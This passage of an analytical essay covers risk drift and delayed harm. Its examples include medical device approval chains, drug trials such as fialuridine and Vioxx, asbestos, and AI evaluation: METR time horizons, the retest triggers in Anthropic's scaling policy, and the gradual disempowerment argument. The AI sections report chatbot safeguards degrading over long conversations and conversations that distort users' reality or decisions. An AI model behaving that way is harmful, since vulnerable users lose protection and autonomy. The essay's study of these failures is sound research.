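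$$1.05^{20}\,r_0 \approx 2.65\,r_0.$$

Every approval follows the rule, and no reviewer ever sees an increase above 5%. If the regulator instead sets a fixed limit of 10% above the original risk, the first change passes because it brings the risk to 1.05 times the original, but the second fails because it would bring the risk to 1.1025 times the original.

A rule that each version must be no riskier than the last would also prevent drift. By induction, the thousandth version would be no riskier than the first. This argument fails if the rule allows even a small increase in risk each time.

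A fixed reference point also makes the increase much easier to measure. Suppose the original device fails in 1% of patients. Researchers would need about 640,000 patients for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% increase in that rate at the usual level of statistical significance. They would need only about 1,000 for each to detect the difference between the original and the version after the twentieth change. So even a regulator that forbids any increase may miss the drift if it compares only neighbouring versions, because it can't tell a 5% increase from none.

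The original can also be a poor standard. If early improvements cut the risk in half, a later change could more than double it and still leave it within 10% of the original level. Comparing each change with the safest version so far would prevent this. That rule would be stricter than many regulators want, since patients may reasonably accept a slightly riskier device that works better.

### Hip implants and pacemakers

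US medical device law relies heavily on comparisons with earlier products. Under the 510(k) process, a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called its predicate. That predicate may have reached the market the same way. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one such chain behind the ASR XL, a hip implant made by DePuy, and found 95 earlier devices.

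The Food and Drug Administration cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. By September, Australia's joint registry had reported that an unusually high number of patients needed a second operation. According to Ardaugh and colleagues, the registry for England and Wales later reported that about 13% of patients needed one within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide in 2010.

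The 95 small steps started from hips that were themselves unsafe. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) reports that the chain led back to three metal hips from before 1976, all of which had long since gone out of use because so many patients needed further surgery. Even a direct comparison with those hips might not have stopped the ASR XL. A fixed reference point can't make up for a process that never required anyone to show that any device in the chain was acceptably safe.

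The ASR XL also combined features that had not appeared together in any single earlier device. Its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and its large head each resembled a feature of some predicate device, which Ardaugh and colleagues called a "split predicate". As with the secret flight's cargo and destination, checking each part separately gave little information about the combination.

Pacemakers and implanted defibrillators go through a stricter process that requires clinical data for the original device. Manufacturers can then change the device through supplements, which often need no new clinical data. *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) counted 77 original approvals between 1979 and 2012 and 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 supplements per original. About 37% of the supplements changed the device's design or materials, an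 average of 28 per original. Fierce Healthcare's *Many cardiovascular devices gain FDA approval without clinical data* reports that only 23% of the 180-day supplements approved from 2010 to 2012, which cover more substantial changes, included new clinical data.

These counts show how much room there is for drift, but not whether it happened. Rome and colleagues cautioned that their results don't mean the FDA is failing to review the changes. Many of the 28 may have made the devices safer. But two brands of defibrillator that the FDA had approved through supplements were later recalled, according to Cardiovascular Business' *How the FDA’s approval process puts the safety of heart patients*.

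Software changes much more often than a hip implant. Since late 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device, an option it has promoted for devices that use AI. A manufacturer that follows its plan needs no new application for each update. Only the version from before those updates can serve as a predicate for another device, so a competitor can't start from a version that has already drifted. But a plan can still allow drift in the original device if it compares each update only with the previous version. If accuracy may fall by up to one percentage point each time, it can fall by 20 points over 20 updates. Comparing each update with the original version instead would limit the total fall to one point.

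### When to retest a modified AI model

Developers of general AI models face the same choice. Suppose a developer runs its full safety tests only if a new version used at least 10% more computing power than the previous one. If twenty successive versions each used 9% more than the one before, none would get the full tests, although the last would use 5.6 times as much as the original.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 instead compared each new model with the last one to have had a full assessment. It required another full assessment once a model had four times that earlier model's "effective compute", a measure that also counts better training methods, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. If each version had 9% more effective compute than the one before, the seventeenth would trigger the tests. This reference point also moves,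 but only after a full assessment. Moving it does little harm if each assessment tests whether the model is dangerous in absolute terms, not just whether it is more dangerous than the last.

The commitments themselves can drift. The first version of the policy, in 2023, required tests every three months. In this early revision, Anthropic doubled the interval, explaining that the shorter one would have pushed its teams to test often but less thoroughly. That may well be true, but a longer interval also saves the company work and lets more untested changes build up. Someone who compares each revision only with the previous one will see a series of modest changes, each with a reason. Comparing it with the original as well would show how far the commitments have moved in total and whether all the changes favored the company.

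### Telling drift from learning in advance

After an accident, investigators can nearly always find a history of small departures from the rules. Rasmussen himself acknowledged that people practically never follow instructions to the letter, even in nuclear power stations, and that workers can disrupt a service by obeying every rule. If 60% of ferries had relaxed some procedure with no effect on safety, investigators would still find a relaxed procedure on about 60% of the ferries that had accidents. To show that drift was to blame, they would also need to know how often it happens on ferries that never have an accident, and accident reports rarely include that comparison.

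Relaxing a standard is often an improvement. The first version of a system often has wide margins because nobody knows how it will behave, and experience can show that some precautions are useless. An organisation that could never loosen a rule would waste money and might keep procedures that make work more dangerous, as the shuttle's leak test did.

One way to tell learning from drift beforehand is to make people write down what result would prove them wrong. By this standard, the decision to fly after February 1984 looks at least partly like learning. Thiokol had made a calculation that a later flight could contradict, and had tested how much erosion an O-ring could survive. The margin was thin, but Thiokol was not relying only on nothing having gone wrong yet.

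In June 1985, inspectors found 171 thousandths of an inch of erosion on the ring, which showed that the calculation had failed. Mulloy argued that this ring had never been able to seal, and that the old leak test had used too little pressure to reveal the fault. The explanation was reasonable, but NASA used it to justify continuing to fly without solving the basic problem. It also kept relying on the 90-thousandths limit for the field joints. As the astronaut Sally Ride, another member of the Commission, pointed out to Mulloy, the failed analysis of one joint should have cast doubt on the similar analysis of the other. Recognizing this did not require hindsight, and NASA had seven months to do so before the *Challenger* accident.

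A record of past decisions can help reveal drift. People who are learning from results should sometimes tighten a limit. If every surprise over several years leads to a looser limit or another waiver, pressure to keep going is probably influencing the decisions. This test isn't conclusive, since very cautious initial limits might justify a long series of relaxations. It works better if the people who judge the evidence don't also have to meet the launch schedule.

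## Drug and chemical harms that appear after the test ends

Some drugs cause harm without early warning, unlike the shuttle's O-rings, which showed damage on several flights before one failed. Patients take these drugs for weeks and feel well, then fall ill after the trial ends, or the harm appears years later in their children.

### How long standard tests last

In 1994, European, Japanese and US regulators agreed on how much to test drugs taken for more than six months to treat conditions that aren't life-threatening. Their guideline, published in the United States as FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety for Drugs* (1995), recommends giving the drug to about 1,500 people before approval. Of these, 300 to 600 should take it for six months and 100 for a year. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) lists the guideline as current in *ICH E1 Population exposure*.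 About four in five of the 84 medicines for long-term use that the European Union approved between 2000 and 2010 met these numbers.

The regulators chose six months because most side effects seemed to start within the first few months of treatment, though they admitted that the evidence on timing was incomplete. Short trials are most likely to find early side effects, so a record built mainly from short trials would make late effects look rarer than they are.

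Companies have traditionally tested drugs for cancer risk in rodents. A rat lives for two to three years, so a two-year study covers most of its life. Companies used to run long-term studies in two species, usually rats and mice, which used many animals and cost a lot (Laan, 2023, *EMA commentary on the ICH guideline for testing for carcinogenicity*). Regulators agreed on a revision in 2022 (Eglovitch, 2022, *ICH signs off on carcinogenicity testing addendum*). Under the *S1B(R1) addendum to S1B testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals*, a company can now argue from other evidence that a two-year rat study would add little. This spares animals but replaces observation over most of a rat's life with a prediction. The evidence includes whether the drug damages DNA or disturbs hormones, and whether rats showed abnormal tissue growth after six months.

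### Rare, slow and cumulative harms

A trial can miss a harm because the harm is rare. If a drug harms each patient with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ patients all escape is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of $n$ patients suffers a particular harm, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below $3/n$. For the numbers in the guideline:

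| Length of treatment | Patients | Rate that zero cases rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,500 | Above 1 in 500 |
| Six months | 300–600 | Above 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| One year | 100 | Above 1 in 33 |

The last row matches the guideline, which says that 100 patients without a serious problem give reasonable assurance that the one-year rate of such problems is no higher than 3%. A drug that killed one patient in 50 during the first year could pass this test.

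The rule works best for illnesses that almost never occur without the drug. Heart attacks also occur without the drug, so researchers must show that it causes extra ones. If 1% of untreated patients have a heart attack each year and the drug doubles that, a one-year trial needs about 2,300 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Adding patients to a trial doesn't help detect harm that appears only after the trial ends. Treating 1,200 people for a month and treating 100 people for a year both produce 100 patient-years of data, but the one-month trial can't detect an illness that begins in the tenth month. Sometimes a short exposure is enough to cause such an illness, as with the acid in the waste tank. In those cases, researchers can stop the treatment and keep monitoring the patients.

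Other harms need accumulated exposure, and watching people who have stopped will not reveal them. Suppose someone takes in the same amount of a substance every day, and the body removes a fixed share of whatever it holds. The level rises until removal balances intake. If the half-life is $h$, the level after time $t$, as a share of its eventual value, is

$$1 - 2^{-t/h}.$$

With a half-life of three years, a 90-day study reaches

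$$1 - 2^{-90/1096} \approx 5.5\%$$

of the eventual level. The level reaches 21% after one year and 90% after ten. Researchers could give 18 times the normal dose and reach the eventual level in 90 days. But a body may handle large doses differently, and some damage depends on how long the substance has been present as well as on how much there is.

An animal may also clear the substance much faster than a person does. PFOA, a chemical that manufacturers used in making non-stick coatings, has a half-life of roughly three years in people but only a few hours in female rats. The level in a female rat stops rising within a day or two, so even a lifetime study at the human intake would provide little evidence about the effects of the much higher level that builds up in people.

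### Fialuridine

Fialuridine was an experimental drug for hepatitis B. Patients in the early trials took it for two or four weeks. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), written by a committee of outside experts, describes a four-week trial with 24 patients at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The drug greatly reduced the amount of virus, and side effects during treatment were mild. But the virus usually came back, so the researchers planned to treat patients for six months.

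The longer trial began in March 1993 with doses below the highest that patients had tolerated for four weeks. For the first eight weeks, its 15 patients reported only fairly mild side effects. In the 13th week, one of them suddenly developed liver failure, and the researchers stopped the trial (McKenzie, Fried and colleagues, 1995, *Hepatic failure and lactic acidosis due to fialuridine (fiau)*). Seven patients had severe liver damage, of whom five died and two survived after liver transplants.

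The damage continued after patients stopped taking the drug. One man had no new complaints and a well-functioning liver when doctors examined him on 26 June, the day the trial ended. He died of liver failure on 16 July.

The total dose doesn't fully explain who fell ill. Another man had taken 1,353 milligrams in the earlier four-week trial with few problems, while a woman in the longer trial died after taking 551 milligrams over about two months, on top of 115 the year before. The more likely cause is damage to mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, which got worse as treatment went on. A slow build-up of the drug in the blood doesn't explain the delay. A more sensitive test later showed that the drug's half-life was 28 to 30 hours, not the 1 to 4 hours researchers had believed. At three doses a day, the level would rise to about six times what a single dose produces, but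 it would be close to its peak within a week.

The one earlier warning was the death of a man in the four-week trial, four months after his last dose. The committee later called him the first clear victim of fialuridine. That trial followed patients for six months, long enough to include his death, but he had also had gallbladder surgery, and his doctors could not tell what had killed him. They discussed the case with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and told patients in the next trial that the drug might have been responsible.

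An FDA task force later argued that researchers should assume a drug is to blame for every bad event it might have caused. The Institute of Medicine committee strongly disagreed, because this would mean ignoring other information that might be important. It calculated that comparing deaths in the earlier trials with the number expected from the patients' illnesses would probably not have stopped the fatal trial. An NIH panel called the deaths "an unavoidable accident", according to BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994), while the FDA sent the researchers formal warnings about their reporting.

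Both sides mainly argued about whether the earlier deaths should have stopped the drug. A less drastic precaution would have been to start fewer patients at once. One unexplained death was a good reason to do that, even though it was weak evidence against the drug. Ten patients started treatment within 30 days, which removed what the Institute of Medicine called the usual "built-in delay for the observation of toxicity". Seven of those ten were severely poisoned. The other five patients started in June, only weeks before the trial ended, and none of them had more than minor problems.

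### Diethylstilbestrol

From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages. In a trial at the University of Chicago in 1951 and 1952, about 840 women took DES and about 800 took a placebo. The drug did not prevent miscarriages, but many doctors continued to prescribe it.

In the late 1960s, doctors in Boston saw eight young women with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer their hospital had never found in anyone so young. Herbst and colleagues compared the patients with 32 women without the disease. The mothers of seven of the eight patients had taken DES during pregnancy, and none of the mothers of the other 32 had. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance of all seven exposed women being among the eight patients would be about one in 2.3 million.

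Most of the cancers in DES daughters appeared between the ages of 14 and 22, according to *Cancer of the vagina* (2021). A trial that ended at birth could not have found them, and longer follow-up might have missed them too, because only about one exposed daughter in 1,000 developed the cancer. If half the babies in the treated group in Chicago were girls, researchers who followed all 420 girls into their thirties would have had only a 34% chance of seeing at least one case.

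Herbst and colleagues could detect this rare harm because they started with patients who had the disease and looked back for a cause. The method worked well here because the cancer was so unusual. If DES had caused the same number of extra heart attacks in old age, probably nobody would have noticed a cluster.

Even decades of follow-up may not show the whole risk. *Cancer of the vagina* describes a review of 420 cases that found a small second peak at age 42. White, Weir and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, used nationwide cancer registries and found higher rates among women born between 1947 and 1971 than among those born earlier. They compared birth years, not individual exposure, so other differences between the generations could explain part of the gap.

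### Rofecoxib

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, in 1999. The company hoped it would cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. In a trial called VIGOR, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller, for a median of nine months. Those on rofecoxib had about half as many serious stomach problems, but 20 of them had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen.

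Merck suggested that naproxen had protected people's hearts. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. The 1995 guideline had noted that comparing a drug with another active drug doesn't show how often an event would occur without treatment.

A trial called APPROVe compared rofecoxib with a placebo in 2,586 people who had previously had growths in the colon. Merck had planned to treat them for three years but stopped the trial early and withdrew the drug in September 2004. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events had occurred in 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on the placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years.

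The published report stated that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months. This mattered in court because many of the people suing Merck had taken the drug for less time. In 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a correction withdrawing the statements about 18 months. The report had described one statistical test of whether the risk changed over time but given the result of another. The test it described gave a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

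The trial had few events in its early months, so the absence of a significant change does not prove that the risk was constant. But other evidence also suggests that the risk began early. Jüni and colleagues combined the available trials in a 2004 article in *The Lancet* and found that by the end of 2000, people on rofecoxib had suffered 2.3 times as many heart attacks as those in the comparison groups. They found little sign that the difference depended on how long a trial lasted.

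Rofecoxib is therefore a doubtful example of a late harm. The drug more likely raised the risk early, but each trial either was too small to settle the matter or had the wrong comparison group. Combining the results of the existing trials might have revealed the danger almost four years before Merck withdrew the drug.

### Asbestos

Nobody tested asbestos on volunteers before builders and shipyards used it, but a test would have had to run for decades to detect mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs. The disease usually appears 20 to 50 years after a person first breathes in the fibres. In 1964, Selikoff and colleagues reported on 632 American insulation workers who had entered the trade before 1943. By the end of 1962, 45 of them had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with 6.6 expected deaths.

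In later studies, the rate of mesothelioma grew with roughly the third or fourth power of the time since first exposure. With the third power, the rate after ten years is

$$\left(\frac{10}{40}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{64}$$

of the rate after 40 years. Leaving aside deaths from other causes, researchers who watched the same workers for ten years would see only one case for every 256 that they would see in 40.

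Asbestos combines all three difficulties. Mesothelioma, a cancer it causes, is rare and develops slowly, and the risk rises with the total amount of asbestos a person has inhaled, some of which stays in the lungs for years. A daily exposure limit would not cap that total, and stopping exposure comes too late for people who have already inhaled the fibres. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, but mesothelioma still killed more than 2,000 people a year there in the early 2020s.

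### Safety problems found after approval

Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 32% had a significant safety problem during a median follow-up of 11.7 years (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). The FDA withdrew three drugs, added 61 boxed warnings (its most prominent kind) and issued 59 safety announcements. The median time to a drug's first problem was 4.2 years, far longer than the trials in the guideline.

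Newer counts cover narrower groups of drugs. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) led to a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were ordinary new warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count in their 32%. At most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had a new boxed warning, a safety announcement or a withdrawal for safety reasons. These drugs had also been on the market for less time than those Downing and colleagues studied. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* (2025) found new boxed warnings on 14 of 37 drugs, and *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* reported a rate of 3.4% a year for its group.

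None of these figures shows how many harms were slow to appear. A new warning can also concern a rare effect that occurs in the first week but goes unnoticed until a million people have taken the drug. The counts also depend on how closely people look for harm. Among the 52 cancer drugs, safety actions followed for 12 of the 13 whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for those analyses because it already had concerns, but closer study probably found some problems that would otherwise have been missed.

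### Alternatives to waiting

One alternative is to look for the mechanism of a harm before the illness appears. Longer tests in ordinary animals would not have helped with fialuridine. Dogs and mice tolerated far more than the human dose for 90 days, and rats tolerated about 2,000 times the human dose for ten weeks. In *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*, Xu, Nishimura and colleagues (2014) gave the drug to mice whose livers consisted largely of human cells. At a very high dose, these mice were seriously ill by the third day, while ordinary mice stayed healthy for two weeks. At a lower dose, ten times the human one, their blood tests still showed liver damage within 14 days.

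That test would have been very useful in 1992, but Xu and colleagues knew which organ to examine and which cells to transplant because the patients had already died. Testing in these mice has a good chance of catching another drug that poisons human liver cells in a similar way, but it offers no protection against a delayed harm in the brain.

Researchers can also use high doses and mathematical models to predict long-term harm without waiting for it, but these methods can raise false alarms. Saccharin caused bladder tumours in male rats, and American products containing it carried a cancer warning for more than 20 years, until researchers established that the tumours arose in a way that doesn't apply to people. Extrapolation worked better for asbestos because it started from human data, but researchers couldn't make such predictions until thousands of people had died. In 1995, Peto and colleagues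 used the pattern of past deaths to predict that mesothelioma deaths among British men would peak at 2,700 to 3,300 a year around 2020. Deaths levelled off in the 2010s at a little over 2,000 a year, so the prediction was nearly right about the timing but too high about the number.

Registries can detect harms that appear too late for any trial to detect, such as the harm to daughters of women who took DES and the harm from hip implants identified through the Australian joint registry. They work best when the illness is unusual or when someone has recorded which patients received which product. Because registries detect harm only after some people have been injured, they can only limit the number of later victims.

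Staged exposure starts with a few people and adds more only after a gap, which has to be longer than the delay before harm appears. In a London trial in 2006, researchers gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412 about ten minutes apart. Within about 90 minutes the first men began to fall seriously ill, and all six ended up in intensive care. A gap of a few hours would probably have spared most of them. Fialuridine would have required a gap of about three months, and DES would have required at least 14 years, which no company or patient would accept.

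Regulators can also approve a drug provisionally. Under the FDA's accelerated approval, a company may sell a drug for a serious illness based on early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, if it runs further studies. Of 52 cancer drugs approved this way, 33 later gained full approval for their original use, 11 lost their approval for it and eight were still waiting. The system does remove drugs, but only after patients have taken them for years. Mooghali and colleagues note that even full approval often comes without proof that patients live longer or feel better.

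### The cost of longer trials

A longer trial can also cause deaths, by keeping a useful drug from people who need it. Suppose a drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and regulators add a year of testing. If the drug might have a hidden fault that would kill 5,000 people before anyone noticed, and the extra year would certainly reveal it, the delay saves lives on average only if the chance of such a fault is above one in five. Few drugs are that likely to have such a deadly fault, but most also prevent fewer than 1,000 deaths a year, and delaying one more painkiller or allergy pill would do much less harm.

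*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) examines the trade-off under a 1992 US law that charged companies fees to pay for faster drug reviews. It estimates that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. This is good evidence against slow reviews but weaker evidence against longer trials, because reviewing the same data faster doesn't reduce what regulators know. The estimate of harm also leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. Downing and colleagues found more safety problems among drugs with accelerated approval and among those that the FDA approved close to its deadline.

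The Institute of Medicine committee took seriously the harm of delaying fialuridine trials, because the only approved treatment for hepatitis B worked in about a third of patients and men infected around birth had a 40–60% lifetime risk of liver cancer. It doubted that longer follow-up or any of its other proposals would have prevented the deaths, but still recommended at least six months of follow-up for drugs that may alter DNA. It also asked researchers to consider whether they had enough evidence of safety to start many patients at once. Spacing out the first ten patients would have delayed the trial by a few months and probably spared most of them serious harm.

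## Short tests and long use of AI systems

Before approving a drug for long-term use, regulators expect about 100 people to have taken it for a year. Developers often test AI systems with single prompts or short conversations, although people may use a chatbot for months and an agent may work alone for days.

### How long the longest tests are

The non-profit METR publishes widely cited measurements of how well AI agents handle long tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's "time horizon" as the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length here means the time a human expert would need, so this horizon measures task difficulty, not how long anyone has observed the agent.

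In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, because it had very few tasks that long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. None of the 228 tasks would take more than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 hours to 55 hours, which is almost twice the length of the longest task.

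METR runs each task six times, but this does little to make up for the shortage of tasks, because repeating a task gives much less information than adding a new one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

METR has since added longer tasks. It published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set, though these times are again estimates. Others are more open-ended. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful.

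Harder tasks don't necessarily require longer tests. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. At four times human speed, an agent needs four hours for a task that takes a person 16, and could do 30 such tasks in five days. METR would not count them as one long task, because 30 people could do them side by side. That makes sense for measuring difficulty, but for accumulated harm it matters whether the same agent does all 30 on the same computer, where it may leave behind files, permissions and half-finished changes. Thirty tests that each start on a clean machine would miss this, like the monthly checks that assumed an empty waste tank.

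Most agents don't yet work alone for that long. In Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code, quoted on the website Ftrain, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes before the agent stopped or handed control back to the user. The figures date from the time of Claude Opus 4.5, so current agents may run for longer. Even at the quoted rate, a service handling a million turns a day would have 1,000 that lasted more than 42 minutes. A turn is also only part of a session, which the user can continue for days.

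### Performance and safeguards in long conversations

Splitting a request over several messages can make a model worse at ordinary work. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) split instructions from standard tests into smaller pieces that together contained the same information, which a simulated user revealed over the course of a conversation. For example, a user might ask for a program that sorts names and only later mention that it should ignore capitalization. Models scored 90% on average when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. Models that went wrong early in a conversation usually failed to recover.

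The scores fell even in conversations with only two turns, so length alone can't explain the drop. A more likely cause is that models commit to an answer before they have all the information. Results from single-prompt tests may therefore not carry over even to the second message. Laban and colleagues found the problem in every model they tested, from a small version of Llama 3.1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, though newer models may do better. The experiment measured how well models did tasks rather than how safely they behaved, and a model that stops following an instruction about sorting names may still follow a safety rule.

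OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) also reports that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period it may give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. A test that ended after the first reply would miss the later failure.

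Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported progress. OpenAI had built a new set of long conversations from realistic situations in which the model was likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in them. Because OpenAI chose hard cases, the failure rate in ordinary conversations should be lower. But the risk to a user depends on whether the 95% applies to whole conversations or to single replies. If it applies to whole conversations, one hard conversation in 20 goes wrong. If it applies to single replies and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 difficult replies has a 64% chance of at least one failure.

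OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to use earlier warning signs when it interprets a later request. In the company's own tests, the model's rate of safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others.

The rate that rose by half in the 2026 test can't have started above 67%, or it would have ended above 100%. Yet seven months earlier, OpenAI had reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations. The 2026 test was probably harder or measured something different, since the model is unlikely to have become that much worse. If so, the earlier figure applied only to the conversations OpenAI tested, not to long conversations in general.

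OpenAI also began carrying warnings from one conversation to the next. A separate model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use if a later conversation raises a serious concern. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI keeps the summaries only for a limited time, so ChatGPT will miss a pattern that develops over a longer period. All these results come from OpenAI's evaluations of its own products.

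### Four weeks with a chatbot

Even a chatbot that never gives an unsafe reply might change how people live. Researchers have to follow users to find out, and the early studies were short. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) followed people for a week. Those who talked to a companion chatbot each day felt less lonely after every session, and on four of the seven days they were clearly less lonely than a control group. The analysis covered only people who completed all seven days, so it may have left out some who stopped because the chatbot didn't help them.

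*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a four-week randomised trial run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers stated their questions in advance. They compared three modes (text, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice) and three types of conversation (personal, impersonal and open-ended). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

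*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that after four weeks, participants were slightly less lonely but also spent less time with real people. Both changes were very small, with regression coefficients of −0.02 (loneliness was measured on a scale from 1 to 4). The study also linked chatbot use to more emotional dependence and more problematic use, with coefficients of 0.10 and 0.04 on five-point scales.

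Random assignment allows a fair comparison between voice and text, or between personal and impersonal conversations. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show what would have happened to these people without one. The paper notes that holidays or the season could explain the changes in loneliness and socialising.

Four weeks is long enough to find effects that start quickly and affect many people. It can't show whether a small effect will grow. If someone sees friends 2% less each month than the month before, the loss after one month is hardly noticeable, but after five years it is

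$$1 - 0.98^{60} \approx 70\%.$$

If the effect instead stops after the first month, the loss stays at 2%. A four-week trial would give the same result in both cases. Researchers could also mistake a novelty for a lasting benefit, since people may enjoy a chatbot for a month and then tire of it. Others may start to rely on it only after a personal crisis, which a short trial could miss.

Small trials can also miss rare harms. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A trial with 1,000 ordinary users would include one or two such people in any week, too few to study. By the rule of three, researchers would need about 3,000 people to be reasonably sure of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one user in 1,000.

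A longer trial with a control group would help, but the product might change before the trial ended. A year-long study of ChatGPT that began in August 2025, when GPT-5 became the default model, would have spanned a safety update by October and a change to GPT-5.5 Instant by the following May. Developers could instead use staged exposure and release each new model to a small group first, but detecting harm that takes a year to develop would require waiting a year, during which competitors could release several models. It may be more practical to follow the same people for years, whichever model they use, and compare heavy users with light users and non-users. It would then be harder to tell whether chatbot use caused the harm, because lonely people may use chatbots more.

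### Disempowerment patterns in Claude conversations

Researchers can find much rarer events in conversation logs than in a trial. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations in which the AI might weaken a person's grip on reality or their ability to make their own decisions, which the paper calls *disempowerment potential*. It separately counted conversations with signs that this had actually happened, which were less common.

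Roughly one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which was associated with higher rates of disempowerment. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the paper estimates that these rates would produce about 76,000 conversations with severe potential for distortion and 300,000 with signs of severe vulnerability. Software development and similar technical topics made up about 40% of use and carried little risk, so an average over all conversations understates the risk in personal ones.

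A one-week sample of conversations can't show what happens to a person over a year. If everyone has one conversation a day and the severe cases are spread evenly, each person has about a 24% chance of at least one in a year. But the same daily total could come from one user in 1,000, if three-quarters of that user's conversations were severe. Many people who have a single bad conversation may soon forget it, while harm may build up in the few who have one most days. Following users over time would distinguish the two patterns but would require more intrusive monitoring.

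### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry from individuals to whole societies. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, government and culture through small steps, without any hostile AI or sudden breakthrough. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
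2. AI systems become able to do more and more of this work.
3. Competition rewards those who hand the work over. A firm that keeps people in charge of slower decisions loses business to one that doesn't.
4. As institutions need people less, they respond less to what people want.
5. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep it in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers may use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion.
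6. Eventually people can't win back their influence, and they may lose the means to meet even their basic needs.

This is accumulated harm on the largest scale. Someone could inspect every handover and find a good reason for it, as with the landlords who all asked an AI agent what rent to charge.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes this argument and a related one by Kasirzadeh, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress. This challenges the second premise, on which recent evidence is mixed. According to Newsroom America, METR found continued exponential progress on tasks that a computer can check, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. Running a ministry or a court requires a great deal of judgment. Still, a society could lose much of its influence before AI systems could do everything, because taxes and wages also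 depend on ordinary work.

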